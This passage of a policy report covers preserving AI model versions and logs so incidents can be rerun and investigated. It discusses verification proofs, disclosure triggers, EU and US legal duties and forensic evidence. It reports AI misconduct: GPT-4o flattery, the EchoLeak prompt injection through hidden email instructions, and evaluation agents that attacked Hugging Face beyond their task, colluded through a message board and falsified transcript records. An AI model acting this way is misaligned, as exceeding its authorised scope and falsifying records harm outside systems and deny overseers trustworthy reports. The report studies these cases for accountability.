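If half of the calculation is wrong, the chance that 105 checks all miss the problem is $2^{-105}$. A provider that made $2^{64}$ attempts to find a set of checks that misses it would still have only about a one in two trillion chance of succeeding.

These guarantees protect customers from being sold a cheaper model, but they are less suited to investigating incidents. By default, FlashProve-Next can accept a reply even if just under half of its tokens break the sampling rule. A provider could rewrite a 20-token sentence in a 300-token reply, or 7% of the text, and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

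| Method | Who can check | Reported cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Anyone with the weights and full input | 258 bytes per 32 tokens; 0.26 milliseconds per token on a 13-billion-weight model | How the tokens were chosen; separate classifiers |
| Token-DiFR | Anyone with the weights, full input and seed | No added computation for the provider | Subtle changes in short replies; separate classifiers |
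| *IMMACULATE* | An auditor without the weights | About 1 kilobyte per token, plus a proof for each audited reply | Anything outside the committed model, such as filters |
| FlashProve-Next | Anyone with an ordinary computer | 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof on a 0.6-billion-weight model | External classifiers; small changes to the text; whether tool results were true |

For 100,000 conversations of 4,096 tokens each, TOPLOC proofs would take up about 3.3 gigabytes and *IMMACULATE*'s records about 410 gigabytes. A large provider could afford to store either. But full mathematical proofs take minutes of computing per query for large models, according to *TensorCommitments* (2026), and Ong and colleagues estimate that an earlier system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token reply. Song's figure is a big improvement, but it comes from a setting with fewer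 checks and a model far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Song is also the sole author and has not finished proving that this faster version keeps the provider's secrets.

For now, a provider that wants to support reruns would do better to sign records computed from the running system and keep TOPLOC-style proofs for later checking. An investigator could use these to find the right version in the archive, though they would not expose every provider determined to cheat.

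### When a provider would have to disclose a change

Current rules often require disclosure of a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers instead:

- *Capability.* The change moves benchmark results past a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or adds a dangerous capability. The provider must evaluate the system again in full.
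- *Drift.* Replies to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. The provider must update its documentation.
- *Component.* The provider changes a part of the system such as the system prompt, a classifier, retrieval, routing, tool access or the computing budget for each answer. It must log the change publicly within a set period.

OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt on 27 April 2025 is a good test case. The edit was meant to reduce flattery, so it probably would not have met the capability trigger. Whether it met the drift trigger would depend on the test prompts. Maths and coding questions might have shown almost no change, while terrible business plans might have shown a large one. The component trigger would have applied regardless of the edit's effect on the replies.

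How useful that entry was would depend on the reporting deadline. OpenAI began replacing the model the next day, so if it had a week to report, it could have disclosed the edit after the patched version was gone. An investigator could still have used the entry to date a transcript, but nobody would have known to save outputs in time. To rerun the conversation, the investigator would also need the text of the prompt, or at least a cryptographic commitment to check a copy against.

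Grok's failures in May and July 2025 show a weakness in the component trigger. An unauthorized edit caused the May failure and a software update caused the July one. Neither change would have appeared in a log that staff filled in when they approved a change. The log has to record what the system is running, which software can do by hashing each component whenever it loads. Abraham and Bucknall's examples of components also leave out serving software, which caused the fault that Anthropic found hardest to find.

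Providers have reason to resist a public log of changes, since the wording of a system prompt or the design of a classifier may be a trade secret. However, the log needs only the time of each change, the component changed and a cryptographic commitment to the new content. The provider can show the content itself to an investigator under confidentiality. Competitors could still see how often a company adjusts its routing, but that seems a minor drawback compared with being able to establish which version was running during an incident.

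Disclosure could also help attackers. If a provider announced that it had loosened a filter on chemistry questions, people would try their old jailbreaks again. Attackers can already find such changes by repeating the same prompts every day, so secrecy protects the provider less than it might seem to. Still, a delay is reasonable for security fixes. The provider could publish a commitment at once and describe the change a few weeks later, after closing any gap.

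Logging would be tedious if engineers had to describe every small change, and their descriptions would be poor. Automatic entries would take little effort, but there could be thousands of them, given how many values OpenAI's fingerprint takes for one snapshot. Providers could keep the complete log private, publish its latest chained code, and post readable notes only for changes to the components on the list. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their proposal would raise compliance costs and leave providers more exposed to audits, and note that comparable rules already exist in aviation and medicine.

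Tuning to the test is a more serious problem for the first two triggers and for the probes outsiders use to detect changes. Abraham and Bucknall recommend rotating the prompts and giving qualified outsiders secret ones, though they don't expect this to solve the problem completely. The component trigger is much harder to game this way because it doesn't depend on how the model replies.

### What deployers can do alone

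A firm that builds on someone else's model can already call a dated snapshot where the provider offers one, log both the model name it requested and the name in each response, and keep its own prompts under version control. Pinning a version still means relying on the provider's promise not to change it, and Chauvin and colleagues observe that customers have no practical way to check that it is kept.

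Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that firms treat a model update like an update to any other software they depend on. The firm first writes down what the model must do. For example, a coding assistant might have to pass 95% of tests on database code, produce valid data files every time and never write code that fails a security check. The firm then groups its test prompts by type of risk, runs each prompt several times on the new version, and blocks the update if any group falls short. It checks each group separately because an improvement in one can hide a decline in another in the overall average.

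Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Code for databases and logins stayed stable from model to model, but tasks with strict output formats often failed. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. If an unchanged model writes faulty code in 20% of runs, it will still pass five runs in a row about a third of the time. They also couldn't check whether the model had changed, because they used Claude's web interface, which has no fixed version identifier.

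A firm can block an update only if it controls when to switch. A firm that pins a snapshot can run the old and new versions side by side until the snapshot's retirement date, but if it uses an alias, the provider makes the switch and the firm can detect the change only afterwards, through testing. Side-by-side testing also leaves the firm with saved replies from both versions to the same prompts. If an incident comes to light after the old version is gone, those replies may be the only evidence of how well the new version can substitute for it.

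## Legal duties to preserve evidence and report incidents

Providers mostly decide whether to save old model snapshots or publish a log of changes. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to keep certain documents and report certain incidents, but none expressly requires a provider to keep the model version involved in an incident runnable. Courts can order a company to preserve more, though the best-known order against an AI developer covered chat logs, not models.

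### What EU providers of high-risk systems must keep

The AI Act's strictest record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI meant for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or biometric identification. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk because a user tells it about stopping their medication, so the ChatGPT conversation of April 2025 probably falls outside these duties.

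Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks, monitor the system in use and identify a "substantial modification". The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the time of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list omits the model version. It also omits inputs that led to no match, so a provider could meet the minimum and have no image to rerun if the system failed to recognize someone.

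For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify whether the log must include the prompt, the retrieved text or the snapshot name. An authority could reasonably argue that a log can't help identify a substantial modification unless it records versions, but the article could also be read as allowing a provider to log only an alias.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Companies that use a high-risk system have a similar duty. The ten-year period in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* applies instead to technical documentation, quality-management records, documents from outside certifying bodies and the declaration that the system complies with the Act. Article 18 also requires each member state to decide how authorities will keep access to these documents if a provider on its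 territory goes bankrupt, but it doesn't require this for the model itself.

These periods are easy to mistake for one. Ku and Siddiqui treated them as a single ten-year duty in their first draft and later corrected the mistake. They point out that neither article requires the exact version to remain callable.

Suppose a firm launches a hiring system on 1 January 2028 using a model released that day, and the system wrongly rejects an applicant on 1 March. The firm may delete the log of that decision six months later, on 1 September, and may then no longer have the input to rerun. If the model lasts 16.4 months, the median in Siddiqui's census, its provider retires it in May 2029, and the firm may then have no model to run the input on. The firm must still keep the system's documentation for ten years, until January 2038. That period starts at the system's launch, not at the incident, so if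 the harm occurs in 2036, the firm has to keep the documentation for only about two more years.

### When the EU duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 12, 18 and 19. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for sensitive purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus left its start date at 2 August 2026. But it seems to have very little to apply to yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. If authorities read these provisions together, a provider whose credit-scoring system causes serious harm in late 2026 may have no duty to report it under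 Article 73.

A recital in the Omnibus's explanatory introduction says the exemption lasts "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", but the Omnibus doesn't explain whether a new snapshot or system prompt changes the design of a hosted system. A firm has a reason to call an update minor, because describing it as significant could bring the system under all the high-risk rules.

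The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give a numerical threshold based on the computing power used to modify a model. Abraham and Bucknall note that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and doesn't address many changes to the surrounding system. Editing a system prompt involves no training, so the threshold wouldn't cover a change like the one behind Grok's "white genocide" replies.

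### Reporting an incident before changing the system

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement affecting people in several member states. A provider that doesn't yet know the details can send an incomplete report first.

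A provider's duty to report depends partly on whether its AI system caused the harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. In one of its examples, an AI system misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Rerunning the image on the version involved in the incident would show whether the system misreads it usually or only rarely, but not what the doctor would have done with a correct reading. The draft also lists significant drops in accuracy among its examples of malfunctions, so version drift could lead to a reportable incident if it caused serious harm.

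After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the closest Article 73 comes to protecting the version involved in the incident. Read literally, the restriction covers only investigations that involve altering the system, and a provider could argue that an ordinary bug fix isn't an investigation. The European Commission's draft reads the restriction more broadly, to cover software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes to the parts involved, as well as changes that overwrite training data, disable monitoring tools or modify log files.

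Even on this broader reading, the provider only has to tell the authorities before it changes the system. It doesn't need their permission or have to save a copy. A provider could send the notice in the morning and replace the system that afternoon. The authority, by contrast, has seven days from receiving the incident report to take measures. The duty doesn't cover routine updates made before the provider learns of the incident.

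Freezing a harmful system can prolong the harm. When OpenAI patched GPT-4o's system prompt on 27 April 2025, a rule requiring it to wait would have exposed more users to the flattering replies. Saving the old configuration before patching would protect both users and evidence, but Article 73 doesn't require it.

The duty also falls on the provider of the high-risk system, which may have built its product on another company's model. A recruitment firm could leave its own software untouched after an incident and still lose the system state when the supplier points the model's alias to a new version. Article 25 of the Act requires such firms and their suppliers to agree in writing on the technical access and assistance needed for compliance, and the European Union's Omnibus makes breaches of this requirement punishable by fines. The agreement could also require the supplier to keep the model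 version involved in an incident.

### The AI Office's power to order retention

The Omnibus also gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sole responsibility for enforcing the Act on most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT. The office has the same responsibility for AI built into very large online platforms. Providers of high-risk systems in these groups now report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

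Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it. It can also order the company to keep all data and documents the office considers necessary for assessing compliance. A company that disobeys can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office may appoint independent experts to help, so in principle it could order a company to keep the version involved in an incident and let those experts test it.

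The article doesn't mention model weights or past versions. Weights and system prompts are stored as data, so an order to retain "all data" could cover them, but a company might argue that it only has to keep the files, not a server ready to run them. The office can also use this power only to check compliance with the AI Act, so it would have a weak basis for using it if a chatbot harmed someone without any suspected breach of the Act.

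Timing may matter more than the wording. When a national authority asks the AI Office to take up a case, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. None of the faults described earlier at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic lasted that long. The office can act faster on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation, but a retention order can't recover a configuration the company has already discarded.

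The office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a family suing a chatbot company couldn't count on getting the results of an official rerun for use in court.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These duties apply to the model rather than to a particular use, so they can cover companies whose chatbots aren't high-risk systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

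A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to submit a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of model weights. They also promise to keep their incident records for at least five years. The code's transparency chapter asks signatories to keep earlier editions of their model documentation for ten years after the model's release. An investigator could use these records to learn what a provider knew about a model and when.

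### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

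The definition is narrow. It includes deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot encouraging one user to stop taking medication would not normally qualify.

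The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to name the snapshot. The statute also requires developers who redact parts of certain published safety documents to keep the unredacted text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also required developers to keep records of their safety tests, detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure, until five years after the model's deployment ended. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought the act closer to California's law. Even the original wording would have preserved only the instructions for a test, so anyone who followed them after the model was retired would have had to use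 a different model.

| Rule | Systems covered | What a company must keep or report | Period or deadline | Must the incident version remain runnable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | High-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least six months | No |
| AI Act, Article 18 | High-risk systems | Technical and compliance documents | Ten years from launch | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | No, but the provider must inform authorities before certain changes |
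| AI Act, Article 75a | Systems under the AI Office | Data and documents the office orders a company to keep | Not fixed in the article | Possibly, if the order covers it |
| AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No |
| Code of Practice | Models of companies that sign | Incident reports and records; model documentation | First report in 2 to 15 days; records for 5 or 10 years | No |
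| SB 53 | Frontier models | Critical safety incidents; unredacted safety documents | 15 days or 24 hours; 5 years | No |
| RAISE Act | Frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | No |

### Evidence for lawsuits

In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if electronically stored information is lost because a party failed to take those steps, and it can't be restored or replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court can tell a jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, or end the case, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

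This duty may be broader than the AI statutes because it covers relevant evidence rather than a fixed list of documents. A model snapshot and its system prompt are electronically stored information, and they are plainly relevant in a case about why a chatbot encouraged a user. But the rule requires only reasonable steps to preserve them. A provider that retired a version on schedule before it had any reason to expect a claim probably did nothing wrong.

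Such claims can come months after the harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service on which users chat with invented characters, in October 2024, about eight months after her 14-year-old son died. A six-month retention period would have ended before she sued, so logs from before his death would have survived only if the company had expected a claim and kept them longer. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

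The best-known preservation order comes from a copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats deleted by users, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The court ended the general duty to save new logs as of 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

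The order preserved the replies but not the models that generated them. That suits a copyright claim, where the publishers can search old replies for copied articles. A plaintiff who needs to know what caused a harmful reply has to explicitly request the model and its configuration while they still exist.

The evidence must also withstand a challenge from the opposing party. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect findings based only on a system's inputs and outputs to be the hardest to get admitted in court. If a plaintiff tested a later version through the API, the opposing party could also object that the plaintiff had tested the wrong system.

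### Deletion requests

Judge Wang's order put the duty to preserve evidence in conflict with users' wish to delete their chats. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for example when a company no longer needs it. The regulation makes exceptions for data a company needs for legal claims and for data that EU or national law requires it to keep.

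The AI Act doesn't fully resolve this conflict. Article 19 allows other law, in particular EU privacy law, to change the six-month minimum for logs, while the GDPR allows a legal duty to keep data to override an erasure request. Because each law allows exceptions based on the other, a provider has to work out which one prevails. A company that voluntarily saves conversations for possible later investigation has no legal duty to rely on.

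Removing names from the logs helps protect users but can change the result of a rerun. In January 2026, a district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. The publishers can still search these for copied text, but an investigator who reran one would be sending an altered prompt. Cooper and colleagues found with Llama that changing only a date can make replies diverge. The investigator might therefore need the original text, either under court protection or with the user's consent.

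Privacy law can also lead to a model's deletion. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took the view that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It added that a regulator might order a company to erase a model developed by unlawfully processing personal data. If that model had caused an incident, erasing it would make a rerun impossible.

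These conflicts mainly concern conversations, memories and sometimes weights. They give providers little reason to discard old system prompts, classifiers and routing rules, but none of the statutes in the table expressly requires providers to keep them. A provider can therefore keep every required document and log, report an incident on time, and still be unable to run the system that caused it.

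## What investigators must save, and who can run the old system

The developer of a model, the firm that deployed it and the person it harmed could each investigate the same incident and reach different conclusions, because they have access to different evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access:

- *White-box* access includes the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer trained the model. Usually only the developer has it.
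- *Grey-box* access includes the logs, prompts, retrieval store and tool records of a deployed product. A firm that builds on another company's model typically has this.
- *Black-box* access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. Regulators and outside response teams usually start here, and so do injured users.

Real access is often patchier. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt.

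### One incident, three findings

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case, a financial assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorized transaction. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, malicious instructions hidden in the input, a model update, or weak checks on the tool that moves money.

The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples, a finding Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate as high-confidence. The firm compares its prompts, retrieved documents, tool records and policy checks, and finds with medium confidence that the suspect document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured. The regulator has only a substitute model to test and reaches a low-confidence conclusion. The firm then files an incident report that grades each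 claim separately.

These grades are based on access, so a high grade doesn't guarantee that a finding is right. Methods for tracing behaviour to particular training examples are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the results of these methods indicators, not proof of cause. Nobody else in the example can check the provider's work.

The firm's finding has a different weakness, because the firm has to test the suspect document on the provider's model, which the provider updates at some point after the incident. If the firm ran its test after the update, the document might have triggered the behaviour on the old version but not on the new one.

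The provider could settle much of this by running the fine-tuned model and the version from before the fine-tuning, each with and without the document. If the fine-tuned model recommends the fraudulent product in, say, 40% of runs with or without the document, and the earlier version almost never does, the fine-tuning is responsible. If the rate is high only when the fine-tuned model is given the document, the fine-tuning and the document caused the recommendation together.

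### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first, such as the contents of a machine's memory, and leave the disk for later. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI systems and list nine kinds of evidence, starting with the one that disappears fastest:

1. The model's intermediate calculations, which the processor overwrites within or between requests
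2. The full text assembled for the model, including the system prompt and retrieved passages
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. The working memory of the server and the agent software
5. Serving logs, including routing decisions
6. The retrieval store, which changes as people add and remove documents
7. Saved records of an agent's actions, and its memory
8. Model weights
9. Training data and the history of how the developer made the model

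An investigator with the weights and the full text can recompute the intermediate calculations, apart from small rounding differences, so a counterfactual rerun doesn't need everything near the top of this list. The full text is essential, and it is usually lost once the request ends unless somebody logs it.

The list ranks evidence by how long it lasts for whoever holds it, and the order can be quite different for an outsider. Weights come eighth because a developer can store them for years, but users lost access to the April 2025 version of GPT-4o within days, while many of their chat transcripts survived. Access to a hosted model should therefore be one of the first things an outsider secures.

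Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest for the injured party to get. Weights and training data last longest and can show whether somebody poisoned the model, but they usually stay with the developer. They may also contain trade secrets or personal data, and no standard procedure exists for requesting them. Someone harmed by a chatbot may have only a transcript and a list of stored memories, and has to request the rest from the company responsible.

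In computer forensics, an investigator can copy a disk and examine the copy later. With a hosted model, somebody else holds the original and may have good reason to change it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity to describe what a developer can do once a deployed model proves dangerous. The developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, prohibit some uses, or shut the model down, which can include destroying it. Filtering outputs or shortening the text a model can take in changes the system state, and destroying the model makes a rerun impossible.

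### What an incident record should contain

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what a developer should keep and show investigators on request. Besides the version and settings, the report can describe the tools and include logs with the sensitive parts removed. The developer should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps, and a log of changes to the model and the software around it.

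Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for this with EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, and public advisories describe what could happen. But Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a genuine request or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. They want the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and a record of how Microsoft changed its defences. With these and the old version of the assistant, an investigator could also rerun the attack and check whether the fix works for the right reason.

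Ezell and colleagues draw on aviation mainly for ways to classify causes. One aviation scheme covers problems in the organization, in supervision, in the conditions before the error and in the unsafe act itself. Their own scheme covers the AI system, its context and the system's errors in handling information. An investigator could use either scheme to list possible causes, but would still need the saved system to test them.

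Ku and Siddiqui propose a "preservation package" for consequential decisions made with a model's help, such as approvals. It contains the model's identity and settings, the evidence and policies behind the decision, and cryptographic hashes that would reveal later changes. The record of what the decision relied on has to exist by the time the decision is final, so nobody can assemble a more convenient version afterward. The package also contains the raw results of repeated and altered runs, and a list of questions nobody tested. Without that list, a later reader might assume that an untested detail made no difference.

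The table combines these proposals with the needs of a counterfactual rerun.

| Item | Who usually holds it | How soon it can disappear | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text given to the model, including prompts, memories and retrieved passages | Whoever runs the product | At the end of the request, unless logged | What was the model responding to? |
| Snapshot name, hosting service and time | Provider; deploying firm if it logged them | When the logs expire | Which system should the investigator run? |
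| Temperature, seed and reasoning settings | API caller or provider | When the logs expire | How should the investigator configure it? |
| Raw reply and any reasoning trace | User or firm for the reply; often only the provider for raw reasoning | When the user or provider deletes it | What did the model do, and what reasons did it state? |
| Filter results and routing decisions | Provider | When the logs expire | Did a filter or another model affect the reply? |
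| Tool results and the state of each tool | Deploying firm and outside services | At the tool's next change | Did a tool fail or supply bad information? |
| Copy of the retrieval store | Deploying firm | At the next edit | Could the model have found a better document? |
| Log of system changes | Provider and deploying firm | When its owner discards it | What had changed before the incident? |
| Weights, serving software and classifiers | Provider | Outside access can end within days; stored copies can last for years | Would the behaviour change if one detail were different? |
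| Replies to altered versions of the incident | Whoever ran them | Nobody can produce them once the system is gone | Did the tested details matter? |
| Training data and history | Model developer | Usually lasts longest | Where did the tendency come from? |

How long the logs last depends on the provider and the contract. According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic kept its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of any storage. If an investigator learns of an incident at one of these customers two months later, the only copy of the conversation may be the customer's.

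Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that developers can extend when an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer storage from the start for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. This seems a better compromise between investigation and privacy than storing every conversation for years, but it doesn't help ordinary chatbot users whose conversations become dangerous without warning.

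Users can save the whole conversation, note the time and the model shown, and copy any stored memories before editing them. If they report a problem to OpenAI, they can include the conversation's ID, which lets the company find the matching logs. But users can't save the hidden system prompt or the filter results.

### Running the altered versions at once

While the incident version is still running, an investigator can send it altered prompts and save every reply. Ku and Siddiqui accept such saved results as a substitute for later access if the investigator planned the test in advance.

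A user who had the message about medication and radio signals could have done a rough version of this over the weekend of 26 and 27 April 2025. They could have sent ChatGPT the original message, a copy without the medication, a copy without the radio signals, and a copy with memory turned off. The saved replies would still have been useful after OpenAI withdrew the model, even if nobody looked at them for a year.

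The number of possible alterations grows quickly. With $k$ details that the investigator can remove, there are $2^k$ possible versions of the message. Testing the original, each single removal and each pair of removals takes

$$1 + k + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

versions. For ten details, that is 56 versions, or 11,200 replies at 200 runs each. Testing all 1,024 combinations would take 204,800 replies.

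The pairs are worth including because either of two details, such as the radio signals and a stored memory asking for encouragement, may be enough to produce the praise. The investigator would then see an effect only after removing both.

Long conversations are harder to alter. If an early change leads the chatbot to give a different third reply, the user's fourth message may no longer make sense. The investigator can keep every reply before the harmful one and change only a detail in what the user wrote. This measures only the detail's effect on the harmful reply and ignores the possibility that the earlier conversation would have gone differently. Having another model play the user avoids that problem but requires guessing what the user would have said.

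A lawyer might ask a year later whether the chatbot would have been more careful if the user had given their age. Investigators can't tell from saved replies if nobody tested a message that included an age. Outsiders can also change only the message, not the classifier, the routing or the hidden prompt. Only the provider can test changes to those, and it should do so before it discards the old configuration.

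### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and outside researchers investigated the incident in unusual detail. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI (2026) also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done.

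| Evidence | What METR had | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files | A small share of communication took place elsewhere |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' raw reasoning | Most lacked some activity, and at least 96 contained falsified tool records |
| Times of actions | Approximate start and end of each run | METR had to estimate the times in between |
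| Main model | No access | OpenAI had locked it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Access with cyber classifiers turned off | It ran only about 5% of the agents involved |
| OpenAI staff | Conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI's own investigation was still under way |

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR couldn't prompt this model. OpenAI told METR that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the model and blocked its own researchers from using it too. Encryption implies that the weights still exist, so a rerun may be possible later, but during the investigation METR had to work from records of what the model had already done.

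METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether an agent would have behaved even worse under different circumstances. The Decoder reports that the latter was on a list of questions for independent investigators that METR had published before the investigation.

A rerun could have tested some of the explanations in the report. METR thinks impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The evaluation's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. If OpenAI spread its tens of thousands of agents evenly over the tasks, at least 6,000 had an impossible one, but only about 1,200 agents used the message board. So an impossible task alone was probably not enough to make an agent use the board.

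One agent recognized that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it." This suggests two possible causes for its next decision, the impossible task and the other agents' behavior. An investigator with the old model could restore the transcript up to that point and sample the agent's next decision a few hundred times, then repeat the test with a solvable task, with the other agents' messages removed, and with both changes. The model would only have to write its next step, so nobody would need to carry out the attack or connect the model to real tools.

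The falsified transcripts would matter less for a rerun than for reconstructing events. Agents had found ways to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. According to METR, this technique did not let an agent see results that were missing from its transcript. A false result in the transcript was therefore also what the agent saw, so a rerun should include it unchanged. The same result would mislead someone trying to establish what the agent did to a computer.

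Possible tampering makes it more urgent to save records early. OpenAI's copy of the messages dates from 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then, agents had gained enough control over the server to edit or delete messages. METR considers it unlikely that they materially altered the collection but can't rule it out. Developers should immediately send such records to storage that the agents can't change.

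According to OpenAI's technical report, the company took a compromised internal software server offline on 5 July, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It switched to a fresh server the next day. OpenAI told METR that the switch erased the messages on the old board, but the preserved storage may still contain them. OpenAI preserved some evidence and repaired the system within two days, so preservation and repair needn't conflict.

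The technical report also claims that OpenAI's production guardrails, which were not in place during the evaluation, would have detected the incident as unsafe. Investigators can partly test this claim without the old model by running the guardrails on the saved transcripts. A transcript is a reliable guide up to the first point where a guardrail would have stopped an agent. After that, only a rerun can show whether the agent would have given up or tried another route.

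Testing GPT-5.6 Sol in place of the locked model would give good evidence about the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol during the attack, but weak evidence about the other 95%. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale, but models of similar size can behave differently, and OpenAI called the locked model highly persistent.

### Developer-run and independent reruns

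A developer can usually rerun an incident sooner than anyone else, as xAI did with Grok and Anthropic with Claude Code. Neither company had to negotiate access or explain an unfamiliar system to outsiders. But Ezell and colleagues note that outsiders can't validate an internal analysis, and that the developer has little incentive to publish some of its findings.

Ku and Siddiqui call a check independent only if the checker is under separate control from whoever made the decision and assembled the evidence, and signs the result to prove that it took part. They treat a check by someone under the same control as a different kind of evidence that needs its own label. xAI's and Anthropic's reruns were useful, but they were not independent by that standard.

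METR was a separate organization and took no payment for the work, but it depended on OpenAI, which extracted the data, supplied about $400,000 in computing credits and could redact non-public information. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important beyond what the report notes. It also admits that some of its judgment calls during drafting were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

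The party that selects the evidence can influence the findings. For METR's first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can't show how many agents saw the message board and stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts chosen because the agents had used the board. METR could then estimate that more than 90% of the agents already active on the board had joined the attack.

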